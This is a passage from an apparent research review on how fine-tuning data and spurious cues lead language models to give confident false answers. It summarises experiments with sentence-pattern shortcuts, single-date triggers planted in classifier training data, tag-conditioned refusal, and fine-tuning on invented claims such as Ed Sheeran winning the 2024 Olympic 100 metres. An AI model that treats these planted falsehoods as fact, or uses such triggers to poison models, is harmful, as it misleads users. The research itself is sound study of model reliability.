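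- Synonym prompts replaced its words with others of similar meaning, as in "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to".
- Antonym prompts kept the grammar but used words of opposite meaning.
- Disfluent prompts kept the grammar but filled it with random words, as in "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under".
- Paraphrases kept the meaning but changed the grammar.

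The scores below are for the instruction-tuned versions of the smallest and largest models.

| Prompt | 1B, own pattern | 1B, swapped | 13B, own pattern | 13B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Swapping the pattern reduced the 1B model's accuracy on exact wording by more than half, while reversing the meaning of the words barely reduced it. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.51 on the same measure, and the versions without instruction tuning had similar drops. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had associated each subject with its grammar. They then built a version of the test for released models.

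However, the learned cue can't be grammar alone, because the disfluent prompts had the right grammar and scored very low. Some antonym prompts also don't reverse the original meaning well. The one for countries says that a place is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment with" its country, a double negative that means nearly the same thing as the original.

The vague wording is a bigger problem, because only the prompt's pattern shows which relation the sentence is about. "Ontario has a fundamental association with" could reasonably end in "Canada" or "Toronto", so a model that used the pattern to choose was using the only information it had. Even a careful reader would find a swapped prompt ambiguous. The experiment clearly shows that models learn such patterns, but some of the answers counted as wrong may not be mistakes.

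That difficulty also affects the evidence on hallucination, which Shaib and colleagues call preliminary. It consists of seven outputs from the 7B model, sampled from cases where the model was right with the usual pattern and wrong with a swapped one. Four of the seven prompts were nonsense, including one about fuzzy toasters and Massachusetts that the model completed with "days of its passage". Among the sensible prompts, the model linked the United Kingdom to "England" instead of the expected London, and Catalonia to "province" instead of Spain. Both answers are the type that the swapped pattern called for in training, which supports the idea of a shortcut. But linking the United Kingdom to "England" is hardly false, and the seven examples don't show how often such errors occur.

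### One date in the text

A single token can be enough to control a classifier. In *LoRA Users Beware* (2025), Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues inserted irrelevant dates, country names or web-page markup into the texts of one class, then fine-tuned models with LoRA to classify texts. In the most extreme case, every training text of that class contained one date at a random position. They then put a date into all 25,000 test texts. The fine-tuned model assigned 98.7% of them to the class trained with dates, compared with 56.0% for the base model. When they put the dates in the other class's training texts instead, the model assigned 98.0% of the test texts to that class.

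In other runs they inserted the date into only a quarter, half or three-quarters of the texts in the class. This changed how common the cue was but not how reliable it was, since every text with a date still belonged to the same class. With one date in half the texts, a 22-million-parameter model did about equally well on clean film reviews at every LoRA rank, but its accuracy on reviews with a matching date rose sharply with the rank. A developer who tested only on clean reviews could easily miss the shortcut.

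The pattern reversed when dates made up a tenth of each affected text. At rank 1, the same small model scored 20.1 percentage points higher with matching dates than without them, but at rank 64 it scored only 7.0 points higher. Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest that the extra trainable weights at rank 64 let the model learn the task alongside the cue. Longer training at rank 1 also reduced the gap, from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000. They stress that the gap never closed, as the theory predicts for any finite training run.

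These comparisons are between LoRA settings, so they don't show that LoRA is more vulnerable than full fine-tuning. They also cover only which label a model chooses, so Mateos Salles and colleagues don't establish whether a stray date could make a model write something false.

### Ninety percent against ten

Unlike the experiments above, *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods, and at a much larger scale. The researchers trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on nine datasets using SFT, DPO and KTO. KTO is a preference method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. In each dataset the planted pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples, which gives 3 × 9 × 3 × 2 = 162 trained models.

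The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models, at 10% and then at 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct answers all lie between 1 and 5 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Maths: correct solutions contain certain words | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Questions on a passage: correct answers contain certain words | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.31 |
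| Questions on a passage: correct answers contain a date | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.32 |
| Questions on a passage: answers never come from its opening part | 0.44 → 0.32 | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.29 |
| Questions on a passage: preferred reply is always "no answer" | 0.47 → 0.11 | 0.31 → 0.28 | 0.31 → 0.20 |
| Writing: replies use a three-word vocabulary | 0.39 → 0.33 | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.38 → 0.40 |
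| Writing: word limit against a set sentence ending | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Writing: forbidden word against a set sentence ending | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.12 → 0.13 | 0.00 → 0.01 |

Before rounding, accuracy rose in 13 of the 27 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in two. Most changes were tiny, and only four of the falls exceeded five percentage points. DPO and KTO did better than SFT on maths at both levels, while SFT generally did better on questions about a passage. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case.

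Two features of the design help explain why 90% often did no more harm than 10%. Most of the planted patterns, such as a date in every correct answer, are in the responses, and a model can learn to add dates without getting the substance wrong. A model could also still learn the task from many of the training examples. For example, the experimenters kept the maths answers between 1 and 5 by adding a final division to the problems, and the worked solutions stayed correct.

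The biggest drop, from 0.47 to 0.11, is probably not due to hallucination, because a model that has learned to reply "no answer" will fail on questions that have answers without stating anything false. Shuieh and colleagues did not count such replies separately from false answers.

The experiments also disagree on the effect of model size. Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models, and in the sentence-pattern tests the 13B model lost as much accuracy on exact wording as the 1B model. The date experiments gave mixed results. When dates made up a tenth of the affected film reviews, matching dates improved the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by about one percentage point and that of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model by 12. Shuieh and colleagues saw tentative signs that larger models were more robust. At least for the sizes tested, developers cannot rely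 on a larger model to remove a shortcut.

### When two features predict the label equally well

In the experiments above, the researchers decided which feature was the cue and which was the task. That distinction isn't in the training data, where both features predict the answer. To find out which feature a model relies on, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on passages in which two features always went together. In one case, every passage in the first class was code with Spanish text, and every passage in the second was English prose. When they then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language.

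They repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, training on both possible pairings of each (confident and happy against hedged and sad, for example, and then confident and sad against hedged and happy). A single number per feature, its strength s, predicted most of the results:

average log-odds in favour of feature f over feature g ≈ s_f − s_g

Each feature has a strength that works like a chess rating, so the gap between two features predicts how likely the model is to label text by one rather than the other. Strengths fitted without a given pair predicted the winner of that pair 92% of the time. The language of the text and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, and whether a passage contained false claims was among the weakest. After training on a set in which falsehood and emotional tone went together, the model labelled a flat-toned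 passage of entirely false sentences by its tone rather than its falsehood, with odds of about 270 to 1.

This suggests that a model will learn little about truth from examples of true and false text if the two also differ in style. The researchers also used a subset of the features to train the model to respond differently to the two classes instead of labelling them, for instance by telling the truth on one and lying on the other. In every pair of features with a clear winner, the model's behaviour followed the same feature as its labels had. DPO produced the same winners as SFT.

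Strength did not fully explain which feature the model learned. With mood and confidence, the model learned mood from one pairing and confidence from the other. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of the training runs produced a model that used neither and gave nearly every passage the same label. The findings also need independent confirmation, because AI agents carried out most of the work from human designs, and the person who wrote it up estimated about an 80% chance that the overall picture is right.

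### Tags that switch behaviour

A cue can also determine whether a model uses an ability it already has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, created such a case with 375 multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared with every combination of two tags, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B", and two fictional respondents, Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under tag A and refuses under tag B, and Bob does the opposite. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on the resulting 1,500 transcripts. Under either tag, the fine-tuned model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

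They then applied reinforcement learning using only questions with tag A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy under tag A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. Accuracy on the same questions under tag B fell from 0.40 to zero. When they trained on tag B instead, accuracy rose under tag B and fell under tag A.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the model mixes fixed behaviours with shares wᵢ, and behaviour i earns an average reward rᵢ on the training questions. The shares come from adjustable scores ηᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(ηᵢ). Training for reward then changes the scores at the rate

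dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Bob refuses every question with tag A and earns nothing, so Bob's share shrinks towards zero. The correct answers that Bob would have given under tag B disappear with it. Reinforcement learning has not taught the model to refuse those questions. It has selected a behaviour that already included the refusal.

The collapse to zero also occurred with Qwen and Llama models, with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, and when two different question sets replaced the artificial tags. The related paper *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* reports the same result with two formatting tags. In a larger version, Barzdukas and colleagues used six tags and 20 behaviours, each of which consisted of answering under three tags and refusing under the other three. Training on tags A, D and F raised accuracy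 under those tags to about 60% and reduced it to zero under B, C and E.

They also replaced the tags with years. The first fine-tuning taught the model a mixture of behaviours: refusing questions dated after 2024, after 2025 or after 2026. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 shifted the model towards the 2025 cutoff, and further training on questions labelled 2026 shifted it again. The model still answered no questions labelled 2027 correctly. Regular retraining on recent questions fixed the failure for the years it covered but did not prevent it the following year.

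These failures are refusals, so they are weak evidence about false statements. Barzdukas and colleagues also tested a more relevant variant, replacing refusal with a rule that picks the option after the correct one, so that B becomes C. Reinforcement learning on one tag again damaged accuracy on the other, this time by selecting the respondent who answers wrongly under that other tag. But in every version, the experimenters had first taught the model the bad behaviour. They present the work as proof that such failures are possible and do not expect natural failures to look much like these.

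### From planted cues to ordinary data

Only the surname and overshadowing experiments measured rates of fabricated or false statements, and in both, the rates rose with cue strength. The experiments with dates and training methods measured only accuracy, and the tag experiments measured accuracy and refusals. The sentence-pattern study reported accuracy scores and seven sample outputs. There is therefore broader evidence that a model can learn a planted cue than that the cue makes it invent things.

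Planting a cue can show whether it causes errors, which observation alone cannot. Zhang and colleagues also examined an existing OLMo model and its public pre-training data, and found that frequent facts tended to displace rarer ones there too. But frequent and rare facts in real data differ in many other ways. In the synthetic data they differed only in how often they appeared, so the imbalance must have caused the errors.

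Most of the planted cues are far stronger than anything a developer would expect to find by chance. The sentence patterns and the dates predicted the answer perfectly. To check how unusual this is, Mateos Salles and colleagues measured how uncertain the label remains when a text is known to contain a given token. In unmodified film reviews and common-sense questions, most tokens that appeared in at least 50 examples left the label highly uncertain, so a single word as informative as their planted date would stand out.

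That check covers one token at a time, so it would miss a phrasing or format made of ordinary words. It also covers benchmark datasets with fixed labels, not the mixed collections that developers use to fine-tune chatbots. Researchers would have to examine those collections to learn how often such cues occur in them and how strong they are.

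## Experiments that teach new or false facts

Fine-tuning can make a model give confident wrong answers even when nobody has deliberately added a spurious cue to the data. Researchers have shown this by varying whether the model already knew the facts in its fine-tuning data, or whether those facts were true, and then testing it on other questions.

### Known and unknown facts

Such an experiment must first establish what the model knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) devised a method for sorting facts by how well the model knows them, which later studies adopted. They took questions and answers derived from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, each question using ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 answers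 sampled according to its probabilities, giving 170 answers per question.

| Category | Top answers | Random draws | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

When asked where Benedict is, for instance, the model named Louisiana, New Mexico and other states, but never the expected answer, Hubbard County. Several American places are called Benedict, so some facts may have been labeled "unknown" because the question was ambiguous. The unknown category still measures ignorance well, since no fine-tuned model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

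Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. Every training answer was true, and the test questions were about other facts. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had memorised all the training examples, and accuracy had dropped. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to peak accuracy but prevented most of the later drop, so the damage came from learning those examples, not just from including them in the data.

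The relationship was close to a straight line:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known examples that the model has learned, and u is the corresponding share for unknown examples. In a dataset that is half unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. Accuracy on such a dataset did fall from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8%. The drop was much larger when all the training facts were unknown. Accuracy on highly known test questions, which the original model had always answered correctly, fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 passes.

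Training on unknown facts also reduced accuracy on seven kinds of question that did not appear in the training data, though the coefficient for u was smaller, at −3.0. Learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at answering questions about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model had learned to give answers not based on its knowledge. But they measured accuracy on a single model, and this is only one of several possible causes of the drop.

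### Unfamiliarity as a signal

A habit of this kind should show most clearly on questions the model cannot answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked there. They start from the training loss. If a model cannot connect an unfamiliar question to its answer, it can still reduce the loss by learning which responses are common among unfamiliar examples. Its best "blind guess" is the one distribution P that minimises

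Σ loss(P, response), summed over the unfamiliar examples.

In supervised fine-tuning, this P is how often each response occurs among those examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on P whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, using two different training sets to produce two models. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were spread the same way, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split over all four letters, while the second's approached an even split between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

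The link between unfamiliar questions and the letters B and C is a spurious correlation, since it holds only in that training set. No word or format in the prompt marks a question as unfamiliar, so the model must be responding to some internal difference between questions it can answer and questions it cannot. Unfamiliarity therefore works like a cue, and it is especially troublesome because it is present exactly when there is little task evidence to outweigh it.

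A model can also learn to link unfamiliar questions with a type of response. Kang and colleagues showed this by training on three versions of a set of trivia questions. When every training question had its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model gave that response more often as test questions became less familiar. The third version had the same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random, and the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the link depended on which questions had the label.

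An ordinary fine-tuning set resembles the first version. If all its answers are confident, whether or not the model knows the subject, the model learns to answer unfamiliar questions confidently, even if all the answers in the set are true.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling on a dataset in which half the examples were unknown to the model. At the accuracy peak, the relabelled model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, compared with 57% for the model that always answered. Correct answers also fell, from 43% of all questions to 36%.

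The pattern also appears with reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues trained models this way, giving 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four letters earns −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also earned −3 and abstained when abstaining earned 0.

### Ignoring the subject of the question

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, argue that training on little-known facts makes a model use a shortcut, in which it relies on the kind of answer the question calls for and neglects the name it is being asked about. For example, when asked for someone's occupation, the model may give a typical one, such as "actor", whoever the person is.

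In one analysis of a single-layer transformer, the model divides its attention between the subject ("Edwin Wallock") and the question type ("occupation"). Each training step moves attention towards the one that is more useful for predicting the answer. For a well-stored fact, that is the subject. For a poorly stored fact, it is usually the question type, and the step then reduces attention to every subject that comes with the same question type, because all these subjects share the adjusted weights. The facts remain stored, but the model no longer retrieves them reliably, and the most weakly stored facts are affected first.

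Ghosal and colleagues trained Llama 7B on two sets of questions. In both sets, the answer to every question about a country was "USA", to every question about a sport "Soccer", and to every question about an occupation "Actor", so the question type predicted the answer perfectly. The only difference was that one set covered well-known subjects, such as Chrysler, and the other covered obscure ones, such as a place called Robinson. None of the test questions had any of these three answers. The model trained on well-known subjects answered 44.5% of them correctly, and the model trained on obscure subjects answered 37.4% correctly.

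This is the closest any of these studies comes to an experiment on cues. The cues were as strong as possible in both sets, so the gap must come from how much task evidence the model had while it was learning. Fine-tuning on the obscure set still improved accuracy overall, since the model scored only 20.1% when prompted without fine-tuning. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the errors were "Actor" or "Soccer", as the shortcut would predict.

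Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that fine-tuning on new facts can make a model less accurate on similarly worded questions about facts it has already learned. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the birth year, death year, degree subject and university of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of them and tested it on the other half. When they replaced the training questions on one attribute with questions about 1,000 people the model had not been taught about, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. For universities, it fell from 44.2% to 17.9%. Accuracy on the other attributes fell by no more than about three percentage points.

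The model also paid less attention to the person's name as its accuracy fell. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original values, the model lost much less accuracy. This suggests that the change in attention partly causes the loss, although the penalty restricts much more than attention to names.

The researchers then trained the model on reasoning questions, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, about people whose details it had not learned. They tested it with reworded versions of those questions about people whose details it had learned.

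| Test question, compared with the training question | Shared tokens | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing "odd" to "even" reverses the question but did little to protect the model, while a long-winded rewording with the same meaning protected it much better. The model had apparently learned to ignore names when particular words appeared, as one would expect if those words served as a cue.

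Dang and colleagues found that a few unknown facts about an attribute did limited damage if the training data also contained known facts about it. When they removed the known facts, the same unknown facts did severe damage. One plausible reason is that the question's wording then always appears with an unfamiliar person's name, so training never rewards the model for using the name to recall a fact.

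Much of the knowledge that models stop showing in these experiments seems to remain in them. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to convergence on either unknown or known facts. It scored 24.8% after training on unknown facts and 38.5% after training on known ones. With help in the prompt, such as solved examples, the scores rose to 39.0% and 42.2%, which closed about three-quarters of the gap. Prompting would be unlikely to help this much if fine-tuning had erased the facts.

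### New facts that disturb old ones

Kaplan and colleagues propose a different cause. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts of the same kinds. Test accuracy reached 93% within two passes through the training data, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained the model without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave similar results, ending at 85–86% with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

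Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly. In the smallest model, accuracy on "maybe known" facts fell from about 64% to 43%. The effect was smaller with Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset whose factual content is incidental. Accuracy on known facts dropped 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below where it had started, though the test had only 229 questions.

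Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations:

- **A habit of answering.** Every training example rewards giving an answer, so the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows. The damage should then be similar whatever the new facts are about.
- **Limited capacity.** New facts push out old ones as the model runs out of room. The damage should grow with the number of new facts and fall on old facts fairly evenly.
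- **Interference.** New facts disturb old facts that the model represents in a similar way. The damage should depend on how closely the two resemble each other.

In one experiment, a model learned the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both conditions. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after the model learned a million places with realistic names, but by no more than 4 points at any scale with random identifiers.

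They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like string with pieces of an identifier. With 10,000 new facts, the fall in accuracy followed the similarity between the new names and real cities inside the original model (1 means identical direction):

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
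| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Pairing name-like places with answers that were invented countries or random codes did about as much damage as pairing them with real countries.

A simple model of memory explains why resemblance matters. Suppose the network represents each subject by a vector k and each answer by a direction u, and scores an answer by how well the two match in its stored table. Learning a new fact j, with answer a, changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

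change = η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer direction under the model's current predictions. The last factor measures the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, in proportion to how similar the model finds Bergadena and Milan.

With many new facts, these pushes partly cancel out, and their combined size typically grows with the overlap times the square root of the number of facts. A hundred times as many facts cause ten times the disturbance, so low overlap can offset a large number of facts. The model gives a wrong answer once the disturbance exceeds the right answer's lead, which fits the heavier losses among less firmly known facts. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions do more damage. It would predict the amount of damage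 poorly, since random identifiers still had a similarity of 0.45 to real cities and did almost no harm.

### Interference or shortcut?

The result is hard to reconcile with a general habit of answering. A model that has given a million confident answers about unfamiliar places should have acquired that habit, yet it still located nearly all the real places correctly.

The test is less decisive against other kinds of shortcuts. It covers only facts the model already knew, whereas Kang and colleagues found the habit of answering on unfamiliar questions. Random identifiers are also easy to recognize, so the model could learn to treat strings beginning with "Loc_" separately and not apply whatever else it learned to real place names. The intermediate names don't settle this, because names with more identifier pieces also look less like places, and a habit that spreads between similar-looking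 names could produce the same gradient.

Interference between names cannot account for all of the damage either, because the wording evidently matters too. Kaplan and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed the names, whereas Dang and colleagues still asked about people with ordinary-looking names but changed the wording, and the damage shrank by about three-quarters.

Interference seems to be a separate cause of false answers that can also make a shortcut more dangerous. It makes the model recall facts less reliably, and a cue that was previously harmless can then determine the answer. None of these experiments measures the two effects together.

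### Documents labelled false

Fine-tuning on deliberately false answers does more direct damage than the earlier experiments, where the training facts were true or at least consistent with everything else the model had learned. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024), LLaMA-7B gave the exact right answer to 28.75% of questions after normal fine-tuning, but only 10.75% after fine-tuning on counterfactual answers.

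In 2026 researchers showed that fine-tuning on false claims can lead a model to treat them as true even when the training text labels them false, an effect they call "negation neglect". They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a programming textbook. For each claim, they had language models write thousands of realistic documents, such as newspaper columns and Reddit comments, with supporting details such as how Sheeran trained. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 on these documents, then measured how often each model's answers treated the claims as true.

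For the Qwen model, that rate rose from 2.5% to 92.4%. It was still 88.6% when the documents carried explicit warnings, either a notice at the top that the contents were entirely false or a similar statement next to individual sentences. Repeating the warnings many times did not solve the problem, nor did presenting the documents as fiction or as the work of an unreliable website. The false claims also affected the models' reasoning. When a user who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds asked who would win a race against Sheeran, the models predicted that Sheeran would win easily.

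Rewording helped more when it also supplied the correct fact. Documents that named the real winner, Noah Lyles, and corrected the other claims similarly brought the rate down to 39.9%. In a small, informal follow-up, the LessWrong user gabeorosan also found that a plain denial had little effect. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or quoting a credible expert who called the claim false, reduced belief in the claim significantly. The user's explanation is that such framings are common in a model's earlier training data, while a bare notice of falsehood is an unnatural way to introduce a text.

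Another possible reason is that minimizing the training loss makes every sentence in a document more probable, including those that describe Sheeran's victory, even if the document opens with a warning. The model could in principle learn to expect those sentences only after a warning. But hardly any other text mentions Sheeran as a sprinter, so little in the data keeps the model from learning the simpler association between the sentences and his name. Scarce data can therefore make a model state a falsehood even if each document, read as a whole, is accurate.

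The models in this experiment gave false answers to ordinary questions about Sheeran, without a cue such as a special phrase or format. The team also did not vary how often any such cue accompanied the claim. The models had learned a false fact and applied it consistently, whereas a model that follows a shortcut changes its answer when the cue disappears.

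## Experiments with missing or ambiguous information

Most of the questions in the experiments above had answers, and a model that got one wrong either lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Researchers can also remove the task evidence from the prompt, so that the model can't determine the answer however much it knows, and count how often it answers anyway. Most of these studies change only the prompt, but one also changes the training data, which makes it better evidence on whether fine-tuning causes the behaviour.

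### Maths problems with no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite competition problems to be unsolvable. They asked for five kinds of flaw and gave a simple example of each.

| Flaw | Solvable problem | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Key information deleted | Sponsors pay $10 for the first kilometre of a 5-kilometre race and double it for each further one. What do they pay in all? | The length of the race is missing |
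| Key information made vague | Nadine has 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones. How many has she? | She has "more than 20" white pebbles |
| Unrealistic condition | A machine makes 30 cans every 30 minutes. How many does it make in 8 hours? | It makes 30 cans every 0 minutes |
| Unrelated object | Three children share 600 marbles, and one gives half of hers to Alex. How many has Alex? | The question asks about Johnson, who is not one of the three |
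| Question deleted | Jennifer's age in ten years and her sister's are given. How old is the sister now? | The question reads only "How?" |

Song and colleagues checked a random sample by hand and judged about 87% of the rewrites correct, so some of the supposedly unanswerable training problems probably had answers. They tested on 246 problems that people had verified.

They then trained four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on competition problems. Each correct answer earned one point, and any other response earned zero. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

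The models rarely abstained before training on solvable problems, and almost never did afterwards. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. On the 246 verified problems, none of the four trained models abstained more than 2% of the time.

In other runs, Song and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares models trained with and without the unanswerable problems.

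| Model | Abstention, unanswerable maths | Abstention, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, solvable school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The three larger models also abstained on 79% to 85% of the word problems written by people, so they had not merely learned to recognize o3-mini's style. The smallest model needed more unanswerable problems in its training data, and abstained about 90% of the time when they made up 30% of its training problems. A share of 1% had little effect on any of the models. At 50%, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

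Every factual question that Song and colleagues used was unanswerable, so a model that replied "I don't know" to anything other than maths would have scored 100%. The result on these questions therefore doesn't establish that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, although Song and colleagues read it as a sign that they had.

### Does the look of a problem promise an answer?

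If every training problem has an answer, features such as quantities and a closing question perfectly predict that a maths problem is answerable. A model that learns this shortcut does not need to check whether the information is complete. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, o3-mini had deleted the statement that a run of whole numbers on a blackboard began at 1. The model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. On this reading, the unanswerable problems work as counterexamples to the shortcut. When they make up a tenth of the data, these features correctly predict an answer only 90% of the time.

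However, adding those problems also changed what the model could earn. With solvable problems alone, abstaining never pays, so the guessing argument that OpenAI makes about tests applies to training too. Suppose that a fraction u of the problems are unanswerable, and that a model unable to tell which ones would solve a given problem with probability a if it had an answer. Answering earns (1 − u)a points on average and abstaining earns u, so abstaining is better when

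a < u/(1 − u)

The threshold is about 1% when u is 1%, 11% when u is 10%, 43% when u is 30% and 100% when u is 50%. When u is 10%, a model that can't tell the two kinds of problem apart should still answer most problems, so abstaining often with little loss of accuracy means that the larger models had learned to distinguish them. When u is 50%, a model that can't tell them apart never loses by abstaining, which may be why accuracy fell.

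Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, varied the reward and kept the data fixed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems that all had answers, giving a reward of r for a right answer and b for "I don't know". Before this training, 70% of the model's answers were right, so the average reward was about 0.70r for answering and b for abstaining. When answering had the higher average reward at the start, no run ended with the model abstaining on nearly everything. When the reward for abstaining was high enough, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the test problems.

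In all of these runs, the look of a maths problem perfectly predicted an answer. The reward completely overrode that correlation, so the correlation can't by itself determine whether a model answers. Similarly, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers in maths without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

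There is also evidence that the data matter even when training uses no rewards. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the prompt states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The gap appeared even in maths and science, the subjects of their extra training. Both had learned by imitating worked solutions, so no reward for guessing had acted on them directly, although the solutions came from a model trained with rewards.

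Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 after each stage of its post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO increased abstention on most kinds of unanswerable questions. But when the prompt lacked necessary context, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had received any reward. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few prompts of this kind. Abstention fell again during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A small Llama model judged all the responses and agreed with people on 88% of a sample, so the smaller differences between stages are uncertain.

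A similar effect occurs in tool use. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues gradually strengthened a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. As its reasoning improved, the model invented more tool use when it had no tool or only an unsuitable one.

### When only the prompt changes

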